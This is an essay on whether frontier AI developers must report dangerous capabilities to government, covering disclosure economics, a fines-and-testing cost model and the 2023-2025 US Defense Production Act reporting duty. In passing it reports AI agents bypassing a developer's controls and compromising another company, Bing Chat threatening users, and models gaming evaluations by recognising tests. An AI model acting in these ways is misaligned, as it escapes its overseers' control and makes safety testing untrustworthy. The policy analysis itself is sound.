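# Whether frontier AI developers must report dangerous capabilities to government, and how disclosure incentives shape what regulators see

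## Why governments depend on developers to learn what new AI models can do

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, though each law has its own definition. Before releasing a new model, these companies usually test it for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause mass harm, whether or not anyone has used them. The standard example is useful help in making a biological weapon. Governments want to learn of such abilities early enough to prepare, and usually they can learn of them only from the company that built the model.

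In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warned of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on the dangers they become aware of and whatever developers conceal stays unregulated. The term alludes to an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a street lamp because that is where the light is. They gave the example of a company that finds dangerous biological capabilities in its next model and has no legal duty to tell anyone. Its executives, having recently watched the US government clamp down on an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, might hesitate to approach officials. The government would then lose time it badly needs, since vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take much longer to prepare than a software patch.

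As of December 2026, US federal law contains no general duty to report a dangerous capability found in testing. A Reuters explainer that CNA published in September 2026 reviewed the closest existing rules. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. All fifty states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. A test showing that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen involves no breach or investor loss, and it involves no deception of customers unless the company has made false claims about the model. California, New York and the European Union do require large developers to make certain reports. Each of those laws has its own trigger, the condition that makes a report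 due, and together they cover only some cases.

### From the training run to release

A model gains its abilities in training, and nobody knows exactly what they will be while it is still being trained. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called this the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but individual skills can jump. Earlier language models went rather suddenly from failing to succeeding at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though researchers dispute how real such jumps are. During training, the developer knows the model's data, design and amount of computing power, while officials know what the company has announced and anything a reporting law has made it file.

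The model then goes through capability evaluations, which are tests of what it can do. The developer can run them itself, invite outside evaluators, or let in a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements. A capability finding is a result showing that a model has, or may have, a dangerous capability. The definition includes "may have" because these tests are often inconclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recorded in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

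At that moment a finding may be known only to some of the company's staff and perhaps an evaluator. According to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay by SecureBio, which builds biological tests for AI models, evaluators' access varies by developer, companies often define the scope of the testing themselves, and nothing obliges them to act on the results.

A company may then deploy the model internally before releasing it, or instead of releasing it, often for engineering and research on further AI models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on models used this way. Officials have the least information about this stage. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they cannot reliably determine which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do, or whether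 staff follow the company's announced safety protocols. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors continually provide information about products on the market, but not about models that stay inside a company. Drug makers, by contrast, must send trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expected economic and strategic incentives to increase the number of systems that companies deploy only internally.

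After releasing a model, the developer starts to learn about its abilities from outsiders. Users found that asking a language model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found a string of characters that made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues concluded from such cases that a model's abilities keep changing during use, because customers retrain it on their own data and connect it to new tools. A reassuring pre-launch test result can therefore become outdated. Officials may also learn a lot at this stage, but so does everyone else, including people who want to misuse the model.

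### Findings, incidents and near misses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. That was an incident, an event in which a model causes harm or crosses a limit that someone has set for it. If an engineer had seen the agents preparing to test the controls and shut them down in time, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. If a test a month earlier had shown that the model could break into other companies' systems, that result would have been a capability finding. Laws built around harm don't cover capability findings, because nothing has happened yet. Incidents tend to become known anyway because victims complain, but a finding may be recorded only in a file on the developer's own servers.

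Records kept outside government have had the same gap. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, all about tangible harms from systems already in use. It did not track near misses or anticipated risks. Their own scheme lists dangerous capabilities separately from incidents, so that evidence of a biological or hacking ability is reportable even if no one has exploited it.

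Developers publish some test results in system cards, the long technical documents that accompany a new model. A notification duty instead requires them by law to tell a named authority about a finding or an event within a set time. That authority might be the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives reports under the state's SB 53, or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favoured public disclosure in many cases, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited staff. It accepted that some information should go only to an agency or a certified auditor. Biological findings look like the clearest candidates for confidential reporting, since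 a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen would also help someone trying to make one.

Most of what officials know about dangerous capabilities comes from companies that chose to tell them. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Mythos, a model capable of hacking, which gave defenders time to repair their systems. SecureBio called this an ad hoc success that depended on one company's decision to act responsibly. Microsoft, by contrast, disclosed little about the failures of Bing Chat, a web assistant released in February 2023 that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. It patched the faults but never published an account of the technical and institutional choices behind them. Publication was patchy across the industry. A 2024 index of 14 large developers, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, gave them an average of 47%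 for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them.

### The case for reporting

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, make the most systematic argument for requiring developers to report. They wanted reporting to raise awareness of risk, improve practice across the industry and give regulators visibility. Awareness matters because nobody can fix a failure without knowing when and how it occurs, and the risks of frontier models keep changing as their abilities do. Industry practice would improve because a developer that learns of a rival's finding can adjust its own tests and safeguards, and because a company that must show its safety results to outsiders has less to gain from rushing. Visibility matters because a national security official who receives a report of a new biological capability can propose further tests or countermeasures.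 Without such reports, regulators risk writing rules for the wrong technology. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address foundation models, the broad models on which chatbots run.

Kolt and colleagues' scheme sorts information by sensitivity. Details of training runs and model design would go only to government. Information on risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute reports of their own. Reports shared with other developers could leave out the company's name, but government would still see it. The receiving agency would need secure systems, technical staff, legal power to respond and independence from the companies. Kolt and colleagues thought governments had yet to put all of these together.

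The paper lists four reasons a company might withhold information: trade secrets, reputation, legal liability, and the fear of being the only one to report. To address liability, it proposes safe harbours, rules that protect those who report from some or all penalties, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. It also acknowledges that a legal obligation to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. The paper proposes a reporting system but does not test one, and it supports the proposal mostly by analogy with aviation, healthcare and finance, where reporting has a long history.

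### Whether to wait for evidence

The catastrophes that reporting is meant to prevent have not occurred, so legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". They may entrench measures that do not work by acting early, or leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive data.

Many people in the debate would rather wait for more evidence before regulating. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects their statements in order to answer them. Governor Gavin Newsom, vetoing the California AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, asked for an approach rooted in empirical evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability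 of disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction against. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted new rules to wait until researchers understood the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. These arguments have some merit, because a rule based on a wrong guess about the danger costs money and effort and can be hard to remove.

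Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased in a predictable direction. Companies choose what to publish, some effects are much harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented accident produces no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Their main argument rests on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it, as a nutrition label does. Limited knowledge can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a duty to document and report, because that duty produces the missing evidence, which a government may never get if it insists on seeing it before acting.

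They list fifteen such measures, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI institute. They respond to the objection that such paperwork will lead to heavy regulation by arguing that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers that it was needed.

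The camps are closer on reporting than the quotations suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which Casper and colleagues criticise at length, also called for a registry and incident reporting, though it did not define a role for regulators in either. Its first author, Rishi Bommasani, later became a lead writer of the California report, which explicitly recommends "evidence-generating" policy. People who want to know the marginal risk of AI before legislating have good reason to want developers' test results.

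Casper and colleagues are less convincing on the burden of disclosure rules. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, a little unnecessary paperwork for some companies, which seems right. But under a duty to hand over test results, a company can reduce what it must disclose by testing less or writing less down. Their paper shows how strong that temptation is. It quotes standard legal advice against putting dangers in writing, and it cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* as a precedent for companies losing in court over risks that their staff had discussed in internal documents. They propose making documentation compulsory, so that a company cannot protect itself by keeping no records.

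### Withheld findings and untested capabilities

Officials may not know about a capability because the developer has withheld its findings, or because nobody, including the developer, has tested for it. A notification duty with penalties and protection for employees who speak up both help with withheld findings, but neither reveals a capability that no one has tested for. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the value of transparency in general cannot exceed what developers themselves know, and that developers alone do not fully understand the technology or its risks.

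Anderljung and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to test a model exhaustively, because it might excel at so many tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a company could miss a dangerous capability even when it is looking for one. Biological capabilities are also hard to judge. A model can write and run a software attack entirely on a computer, whereas a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous biological ability to emerge along a spectrum of "uplift", the extent to which a model helps a user, with no clear line to cross. Two competent teams could disagree about whether the same results contained anything to report.

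If more people tested models, fewer capabilities would go unexamined, and outside researchers have been willing to help. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for independent evaluators, because companies' terms of service often prohibited safety research and exposed researchers to bans or legal action. SecureBio proposes protecting developers too, by relieving them of some liability if they submit a model for independent testing and fix what the testers find. Both proposals encourage testing. A duty to notify the government, without a duty to test, applies only once a company has found something, so it gives the company no reason to test and may discourage it from testing.

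## When a developer gains by reporting, staying silent or not testing

In the early 1980s, economists began to model what sellers do with private information about their products. A frontier developer that has tested its AI system's capabilities is in a similar position. It can report what it found or stay silent, and it could have avoided finding anything by not running the test. The economic models show which choice is best for the seller under stated assumptions, several of which do not hold for AI.

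### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller cannot lie but may stay silent or say something vague and true. If the seller stays silent, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by mentioning them. "At least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Vagueness gains the seller nothing, so the seller states the true number. Economists call this unravelling. It implies that if lying is illegal, a law compelling disclosure would add nothing.

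Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party chooses which data to show a decision-maker. In one of his examples, a regulated firm can withhold data from its regulator but cannot falsify it. The regulator assumes that whatever is missing is unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything relevant. By this logic, officials should treat a developer that publishes no biological test results as if the results were alarming, and developers with reassuring results would hurry to publish them.

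Reporting a dangerous capability can bring delay and restrictions for an AI developer. Publishing even good results may carry security risks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that describing safeguards and how a company stress-tests them could expose weaknesses to attackers. A developer may therefore have an innocent reason to stay silent, which makes its silence weaker evidence of bad results.

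Outsiders must also be able to check what the firm discloses. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's statement that its model gives novices no meaningful help with weapons is closer to the doctor's claim, unless an outside evaluator has repeated the tests.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports only the most favourable ones, and the buyer, knowing this, assumes that the omitted facts are no better than the worst one reported. A small government office reading a long system card is in much the same position. Grossman's buyers can pay less for a box with no label, but an official who rightly suspects the worst of a silent company still needs the power to demand tests or delay a release.

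### When outsiders cannot tell whether there is any news

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In Milgrom's, the decision-maker can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption that Milgrom himself called extreme. Dye (1985) dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. If investors cannot tell whether managers have any news, managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers who have no news.

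To apply Dye's reasoning to the apples, suppose that a box is equally likely to hold any number from zero to 100, and that only half of all sellers have counted theirs. A silent seller may be hiding a poor box or may not know what is in it. Buyers who allow for both possibilities will pay a silent seller for about 41 apples, so sellers who have counted fewer than 41 stay silent and those who have counted more disclose their number. If nine in ten sellers have counted, the cut-off falls to about 24. Unravelling is complete only when buyers are certain that every seller has counted.

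Officials are rarely certain which tests an AI developer has run, and a developer cannot easily prove that it never ran one. Silence has also become more common. Casper and colleagues note that the code, models and methods behind most leading systems were broadly available before 2020, and that developers have since disclosed more selectively. Officials can still infer something from silence about pathogen tests, because leading developers usually run them, but they can infer very little from silence about an unusual capability that few people have thought to test. A developer with a capability finding also has more reason to stay silent than Dye's managers did, because reporting the finding can affect the business itself.

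### What a fine has to achieve

If regulators cannot infer from a developer's silence that it is hiding something, legislators can penalize the silence. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model a person who has done something harmful and can either report it and pay a certain sanction, or stay silent and risk an examination that leads to a larger one. The person reports if the certain sanction is no greater than the larger one multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the authority sets these two amounts equal, it deters harmful acts exactly as much as it would without self-reporting, and it saves the cost of examining people who have already reported. Risk-averse people are also better off, because they pay a known amount.

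In a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has found a dangerous capability and reporting it would cost R = 100 (in millions of dollars, say) in delay and restrictions. If the developer conceals the finding, there is a chance q = 0.2 that it comes out anyway, perhaps through an employee or an outside researcher. The developer then faces the same delay and restrictions and also pays a fine F = 50. Concealing therefore costs 0.2 × (100 + 50) = 30 on average, compared with 100 for reporting, so the developer conceals.

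Reporting pays only if R, the loss from restrictions, is no greater than q(R + F), where q is the chance of exposure and F is the fine. F must therefore be at least R(1 − q)/q. With R at 100, the fine has to reach 400 if q is 0.2, but only 100 if q is 0.5. A developer that expects to be found out is only deciding when to accept the restrictions, so a moderate fine can be enough to make it report. If the units are millions of dollars, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would make reporting pay only if the chance of exposure were above 99%.

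Kaplow and Shavell assume that examinations are accurate and that the authority can set both sanctions as it likes. Neither assumption fits AI well. Officials who examined a model might miss the capability or misjudge unclear results. And much of what a developer loses by reporting comes from restrictions meant to protect people, not from sanctions. Officials cannot ease those restrictions to reward reporting, as they could reduce a fine.

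Penalties can also discourage disclosure if the money goes to customers. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who must compensate buyers if found to have hidden bad news. Because buyers might be compensated, they pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, which makes silence more profitable. Over a wide range of cases, larger damages led to less disclosure. In the version published in 2017, Dye found the same effect when the chance of being caught rose. A fine paid to the state does not raise the price in this way, so the example is unaffected, but the problem would matter to a legislator who wanted to enforce reporting through customers' lawsuits.

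### The choice not to test

Unlike the offender in Kaplow and Shavell's model, who knows what happened, a developer can choose not to test for dangerous capabilities, and a disclosure duty can make that choice more attractive. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory. They called this result paradoxical, but buyers' assumptions explain it. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent firm has tested its product and disliked the result. If disclosure is mandatory and firms comply, silence means that the firm has not tested, so buyers assume the product is average.

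Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, examined in more detail how disclosure rules affect testing. Each firm in their model can pay to learn how much harm, h, its product will cause. If it must disclose the answer, knowing h is worth its average profit over all possible values of h, minus the profit it would make if consumers assumed the average harm: E(π(h)) − π(E(h)), where π is profit and E an average. The difference is positive because a firm that knows the risk can set a better price, so firms still run cheap tests. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can also hide a bad result, which makes the test worth more, so more firms run it.

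Either rule can be better for society in this model. Voluntary disclosure is better if the extra testing produces enough good news for consumers to outweigh the bad news that firms hide. This only weakly supports letting AI developers stay silent, because officials most need to hear bad news, which no firm in the model volunteers. Extra testing under a voluntary rule would help the public only if developers improved their safeguards in response, or reported for reasons outside the model.

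Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who are free to stay silent spend too much on acquiring information, and that society benefits from making them disclose it. Only buyers might need a right to stay silent, as when a mining company surveys land it hopes to buy. Developers are sellers, so Shavell's result supports making them disclose. But his model is about what information is worth in a sale, whereas the main beneficiaries of a test for dangerous biological capabilities are people who may never buy anything from the developer. A developer that ignores their interests will probably test too little.

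To add this choice to the example, suppose the capability is present with probability p = 0.3 and the test costs 3. Testing and reporting then costs 3 + 0.3 × 100 = 33 on average. A developer that does not test bears the restrictions only if the capability is present and is discovered anyway, which costs 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 on average. It pays no fine, because it had no finding to conceal. The table gives the average cost of each choice under different rules.

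| Rule | Test and report | Test and conceal | Do not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 33 | 9 | 6 |
| Duty with a fine of 50 | 33 | 12 | 6 |
| Duty with a fine of 400 | 33 | 33 | 6 |
| Fine of 100, chance of exposure raised to 0.5 | 33 | 33 | 15 |
| Fine of 50, cost of reporting cut to 10 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Not testing is cheapest even without a duty to report, because the test costs money and the developer in the example gains nothing from knowing the result. Real developers do gain, since they need to know what they are selling and which safeguards it requires. Suppose this knowledge is worth 10. Without a duty, testing and concealing any finding costs only 3 more than not testing, so the developer tests and conceals. A fine of 50 raises the extra cost to 6, and the developer still tests and conceals. A fine of 400 raises it to 27, and the developer stops testing. The higher fine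 was meant to bring concealed findings to officials, but it leaves the developer unaware of the danger and with less reason to add safeguards.

Developers that already suspect their model has a dangerous capability gain the most from not testing. At a fine of 400, not testing saves a developer 3 + 80p, where p is the chance it assigns to the model having the capability. The saving is 7 if that chance is 5% and 75 if it is 90%. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* covers a related case, in which owners know more about their assets than buyers do even before the owners investigate. Mandatory disclosure then no longer gives the best possible outcome, as it does when both sides start out equally informed. AI developers usually have some idea of what a test will show, if only from how earlier models performed.

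### How to make testing pay

The most direct remedy is to require the test. In the example, the expected penalty for skipping it would have to exceed 27. If officials could punish the omission only after the capability had come to light, they would catch the developer only 6% of the time, so the penalty would have to be at least 450. Checking beforehand that a company has run the tests is much easier.

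The law must also say what counts as a test. Arnold and Llerena (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026) warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies have an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, it should also make them disclose what they learn, but regulators know too little to do that. US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. An AI developer could similarly test a model on a prescribed set of biology questions and never check how much more it can do with better prompting or laboratory software.

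Protecting employees who speak up or giving outside evaluators more access would raise q, the chance of exposure. This makes it much easier to enforce reporting by developers that have tested, but it does less to get developers to test. At q = 0.5, not testing costs 15, well below the 33 for testing and reporting. Even if exposure were certain, not testing would cost only 30, because the developer would face the same restrictions but save the price of the test. Better detection still has a large benefit that the developer's costs don't capture, because officials may learn of the capability from outsiders even if the developer never tested for it.

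A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting. If a developer that reports pays only r, testing and reporting costs 3 + 0.3r, which is no more than the cost of not testing (6) as long as r is at most 10. By Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a developer that already has a finding would report it at any r up to 30, the cost of concealment with a fine of 50. The safe harbour therefore has to be more generous to get developers to test as well as report. It also weakens deterrence somewhat, because a company that builds a dangerous model and reports it pays less than it would expect to pay if it concealed the model. Combining the remedies allows a less generous safe harbour, since with q at 0.5, developers would still test and report with r as high as 40.

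Cutting a developer's loss from reporting from 100 to 10 would be hard when most of it comes from restrictions that officials have good reason to impose. Governments could still reduce the avoidable part by deciding quickly and keeping the report confidential. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for having looked for problems. They also favour periodic reports on unreleased models, which they say would remove the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch. None of this would help much if a single report could keep a company's best model off the market for months. In that case, someone else would have to bear some of the loss, such as a government that compensates the company for the delay.

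### What the example leaves out

The developer in the example cares only about fines and restrictions, but concern for its reputation could change its choice. If exposure also cost it 350 in lost trust, a fine of 50 would be enough to make reporting the better choice. But openness can hurt a reputation too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* predicts that developers will be reluctant to share stress-test results that show weak safeguards. Arnold and Llerena argue that under voluntary reporting, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

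Some dangerous capabilities are good advertising. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems is also likely to be good at securing them, so its developer may want customers to know. Help with growing a pathogen has far less commercial appeal, so a company would lose little business by keeping quiet about it. Officials may therefore learn about hacking capabilities sooner than biological ones, because developers market them.

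Liability gives a company a reason to find dangers early. Polinsky and Shavell show that if a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome. Consumers don't need to know the risk, because the price reflects it and the firm will compensate them for any harm. This result does not hold for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and money could not compensate the dead. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* also finds that whether mandatory disclosure or liability works better depends partly on whether the firm faces substantial liability. A reporting duty matters most for developers that expect to pay little for a disaster.

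The people who run AI companies may also sincerely want to prevent an attack. If so, they value warning the government for its own sake, which offsets some of the disadvantages of reporting. But well-meaning people also avoid unwelcome knowledge. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting? (2026)*, which tests whether AI models look up safety evidence when doing so is optional, reviews experiments on this avoidance in humans. In versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money another receives, players used uncertainty about the other's payoff as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. The paper also cites broader research on people putting off information that would oblige them to act. An executive who sincerely wants to prevent an attack might therefore still postpone a biological evaluation until after a launch.

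Competition can discourage a developer from testing and reporting, or encourage it to do so. A company that tests and reports may lose customers to rivals that skip the test and release their models on time. Competition can also lead firms to hide good news. Hotz, an economist at Duke University, helped to show that firms may hide high quality even when disclosure costs nothing, because better-informed customers would compare prices more closely and force them down. On the other hand, once one developer reports a capability, officials have reason to ask its competitors about it. A competitor that says it has not looked becomes less believable, and officials start to treat its silence as a bad sign, as Grossman described.

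Recent formal models of AI regulation cover some of these interactions but focus on other decisions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation (2025)* models a regulator choosing whether to set minimum safety levels for the maker of a general-purpose model or for the specialist that adapts it. *Media and responsible AI governance (2025)* is closer to the problem of concealment. In its model, a regulator either trusts developers or requires verification before deployment, and commentators can investigate developers' claims, much as journalists and researchers would raise q in the reporting example. *The Oracle's Gambit (2026)* analyses when to release a model and applies its game to real releases. The game needs the model's capabilities as rates per round of play, which nobody can observe directly, so a panel of language models estimates them from benchmark results. Anyone putting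 real numbers into the reporting example would have the same difficulty with p and q, and developers would probably dispute any estimate of R.

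## The US federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

Only one US federal rule has required developers to give the government the results of dangerous-capability tests. President Biden created it through Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Because an executive order can only use powers the president already has, Biden needed an existing law that let the government demand information from private companies. He chose the Defense Production Act.

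### How a Korean War law came to cover AI

Congress passed the Act in 1950 to keep industry supplying the armed forces during the Korean War. Its best-known powers let the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and pay for new production capacity. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) recounts that President Ford used the Act to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and that President Trump used it during the pandemic to make General Motors produce ventilators.

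The reporting duty relied on section 705 of the Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to administer the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency better known for export controls, uses this power to survey whole industries, and companies must answer, according to its instructions. In fiscal year 2025, BIS began studies of munitions suppliers and of firms that make the starting chemicals for medicines, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year. Most such surveys ask about jobs, suppliers, finances and research, but the AI survey also had to ask whether a product could help somebody make a weapon.

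### Which models the order covered

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". These are broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One example in the definition is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire a biological weapon. A model counts even if it has safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous ability.

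A company can't apply that definition until it knows what its model can do, so the order also set a threshold that a company can check in advance. Until the Commerce Department chose something else, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* cites a congressional estimate that this was slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-4, its best model at the time. Unlike a threshold based on test results, one based on computing power can't be escaped by not testing. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objected that a model could be dangerous without reaching the threshold.

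For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 calculations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. Section 4.2 gives no reason for the difference. The likely reason is that a model trained only on genes or proteins needs far less computing power than one trained on a large share of the internet, but might still help someone redesign a virus. A single threshold of 10^26 would probably have missed all of these specialized models. The higher threshold still applied to a general chatbot that was trained on thousands of virology papers and could guide a novice through laboratory work, because most of its training data was ordinary text.

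### What companies had to report

Companies had to report any current or planned training of a covered model and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they secured those weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so officials assessing a model's danger also need to know how easily someone could steal it.

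Lastly, companies had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out a system's flaws and dangerous abilities, and the measures they had taken in response. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: lowering the barriers to biological weapons for people outside governments, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself.

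The duty covered findings about capabilities even when no incident had occurred. But section 4.2 did not require developers to run tests, so a developer that had never tested its model's biological abilities could truthfully report that it had no results. It still had to tell officials that the model existed, and they could then ask why the developer had not tested it.

The order also sought information from sources other than developers. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power, which would give officials some idea of who could train a covered model. Under a separate emergency-powers law, the Commerce Department was to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. Reports from suppliers could have exposed a developer that tried to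 conceal a training run.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent the first requests on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, as a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop covered models. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said at Stanford that companies would have to share their safety data every time they trained a new large language model, but she did not say what the government might do with the data. Three days after the survey went out, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that officials had used the Act to compel these reports.

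Ben Buchanan, the White House's AI adviser, said the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before companies released them (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The duty was poorly suited to that purpose. Section 4.2 gave officials no power to delay a release, and companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so their results might not be comparable. NIST had until July to write its guidance, and some people working with the agency thought it lacked the money and expertise to do it properly.

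### The quarterly reports proposed in September 2024

BIS later called the January request a pilot survey. On September 9, 2024, it proposed a permanent reporting system, and the full text appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future*, BIS's existing rules required companies to answer a survey only when BIS sent them one. Under the proposal, they would have to report four times a year without being asked.

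A company would email BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 if it had trained a model above the threshold or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do so in the next six months. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order, including red-team results, and could add others related to safety or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct incomplete answers, and 7 days to clarify anything BIS asked about. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

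Under this schedule, officials would have heard about training runs early but might have heard about dangerous capabilities late. Suppose a company discovers on April 16 that its new model gives useful help with a biological weapon. Its next email is due on July 15 and need only identify the training run. The company reports the test results later, when it answers BIS's questions. Even if BIS sends those questions on July 15, the company has until August 14 to reply, about four months after the discovery, and it may have released the model by then. The proposal had no faster deadline for alarming findings. BIS wanted a regular schedule so that companies could plan their work, and it invited comments on alternatives.

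BIS also left specialised biology models for a separate survey. It estimated that the remaining companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. It expected the thresholds to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them large. If there were 15, each would spend an average of about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

### What became of the reports

The Commerce Department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers by September 2024, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. No known public document shows which companies responded, whether any of them reported a dangerous capability, or whether officials acted on the responses.

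In July 2024 Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce whose division carried out industry surveys, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. In *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2024), she named the misuse of AI as a coming national security challenge and asked Congress to renew the survey power, but did not mention the AI survey. A successful example would have helped her case, though the confidentiality rules might have kept her from giving one. Section 705 prohibits officials from publishing what companies submit unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from the lack of news, since BIS would probably have been just as quiet if a company had reported a frightening biological result.

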